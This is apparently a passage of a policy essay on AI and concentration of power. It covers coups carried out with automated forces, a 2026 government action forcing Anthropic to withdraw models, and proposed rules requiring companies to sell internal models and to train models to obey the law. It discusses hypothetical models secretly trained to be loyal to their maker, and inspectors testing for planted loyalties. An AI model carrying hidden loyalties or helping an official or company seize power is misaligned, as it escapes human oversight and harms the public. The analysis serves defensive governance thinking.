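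A coup may need only a few battalions, so the average level of automation across a country's forces is a poor measure of the danger. A country with two million human soldiers could still be vulnerable if machines guarded the parliament, the broadcasters and the military's communications. A new police or border force might automate faster than an old army because it would have fewer traditions and less equipment to replace.

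People who agree with Steckler should worry more if a government buys armed systems that can launch, move and fire without a crew, especially for use inside its own country. It also matters how many people must agree before such a system acts, and whether one office can change its instructions through a software update. People who expect a quick military takeover should worry less if armies use AI mainly for planning and maintenance over the next few years, or if each weapon still needs several people to operate it. An army could get direct evidence by giving its automated units an unlawful order during an exercise and counting how many refuse.

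### Who could stop a company, and who could stop the state

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a leading AI company. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models before release, and said that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

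This is good evidence against the idea that a company could outgrow the state while officials did nothing. The government used powers it already had, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. But the government succeeded because Anthropic complied. The company had staff, offices and bank accounts within the government's reach, and no AI that could have protected them. It is also much easier for officials to check whether a model is still on sale than whether a company still uses it internally, and Cotra's concern is a company that keeps its best AI to itself.

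The episode is less reassuring about the state, because an administration that can take away a rival's models within a day could do so to help a friendly company, or could return them only if the rival changed whom they obey. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's article, thinks partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering nations. The executive branch might then control in detail what the most advanced AI was aligned to.

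Courts could overturn an improper order, but an order that lasts 19 days may end before they rule. A legislature could restrict the government's powers if it knew how officials were using them, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Congress could also demand information from the companies. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full METR report.

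AI companies can refuse a government too, as Anthropic did when the Department of War wanted it to give up its safeguards, but a company that needs the government's permission to sell its products may struggle to keep refusing. Foreign governments can limit what a usurper does abroad, and a Chinese model only three months behind American ones makes it harder for any American leader to dominate the world, but this doesn't help Americans much if their own government turns on them.

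For now, the best protection against a president who tries to seize power is still that he or she needs people to carry out orders. As AI takes over that work, a country could preserve some protection by separating the power to halt an AI model from the power to use it, so that no official would gain control of a model by stopping it. For example, the executive might be able to suspend a dangerous model for two weeks but need approval from a court or the legislature to suspend it for longer.

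Future disputes will show how well these checks work. It would be reassuring if a court struck down an order against an AI company and the government obeyed. It would be much more worrying if a government made a model's release conditional on loyalty to the president than if it delayed the release for safety tests. If a company openly defied a lawful order and kept operating, that would show that the lesson of June 2026 no longer held.

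### Selling every model and making models obey the law

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, so that none gets far ahead. She thinks this would be difficult to arrange, and that a closer race would leave developers less time to make their AI safe. The second problem would disappear if alignment were already solved, but companies may have to choose how hard to race before they have solved it.

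She is more interested in two rules for the companies themselves. The first would require a company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. Armies, auditors and rivals would then have the same AI as the leading company, and nobody would have to rely on its goodwill for protection.

The rule would conflict with some precautions companies take against other dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Under a strict version of the rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A less strict version could require sales to approved defenders, such as software companies, independent auditors and several branches of government. That would reduce the risk from criminals, but whoever approved the buyers would have considerable power. The government's action in June is also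 a problem for the rule, because officials who force a model off the market could give its developer the exclusive access that the rule forbids.

Groups with access to the same model could still have unequal power. A company with a huge data centre could run a million copies, while a newspaper or a small country could afford ten. The company might also sell a version that refuses dangerous requests and keep one that doesn't. Delays in selling would matter more as research accelerated. At ten times the usual pace, a permitted delay of three months would give the company a lead equal to thirty months of ordinary progress. The rule would therefore have to cover the unrestricted version and shorten the permitted delay as progress sped up.

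Her second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. This addresses a danger that the first rule misses, which is that the leader's best model could be secretly loyal to its maker even after an army buys it. But the rule would restrain a company head more than a head of state, who can change the law or replace the people who interpret it.

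The internal controls may be easier to put in place than reliable obedience to the law. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that AI used only inside a company could let the company accumulate power unnoticed. They propose rules about which employees may use the strongest systems, a board to oversee internal use, and disclosure to cleared staff and government agencies. Other industries already accept similar limits, such as the restrictions on what laboratories may do internally with dangerous pathogens, whether or not they sell anything. Stix and colleagues also found that most of the more than 20 existing and proposed US and EU legal texts they examined could be read as covering internal use, so regulators might be able to start before legislators write new laws.

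Both of Cotra's rules need an outsider to check that companies comply. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a small team can learn a great deal in eleven weeks if the company cooperates. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not risk losing access that way, but if it answered only to the president, the president could use it to obstruct chosen companies.

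The two rules work better together than separately. Outsiders who could buy a model could test it for hidden loyalties, and an inspector could confirm that the company was using the same model internally. Even together, the rules would not deal with a company that had far more computing power than its customers, or a government that could override the inspector. A trial would show whether the rules are otherwise practical. If inspectors repeatedly found internal models that companies had failed to declare, or if auditors could not find loyalties that a developer had planted as a test, the rules would offer little protection. If inspectors and auditors caught most undeclared models and planted loyalties, a company head would find it much harder to keep a secret advantage long enough to use it.
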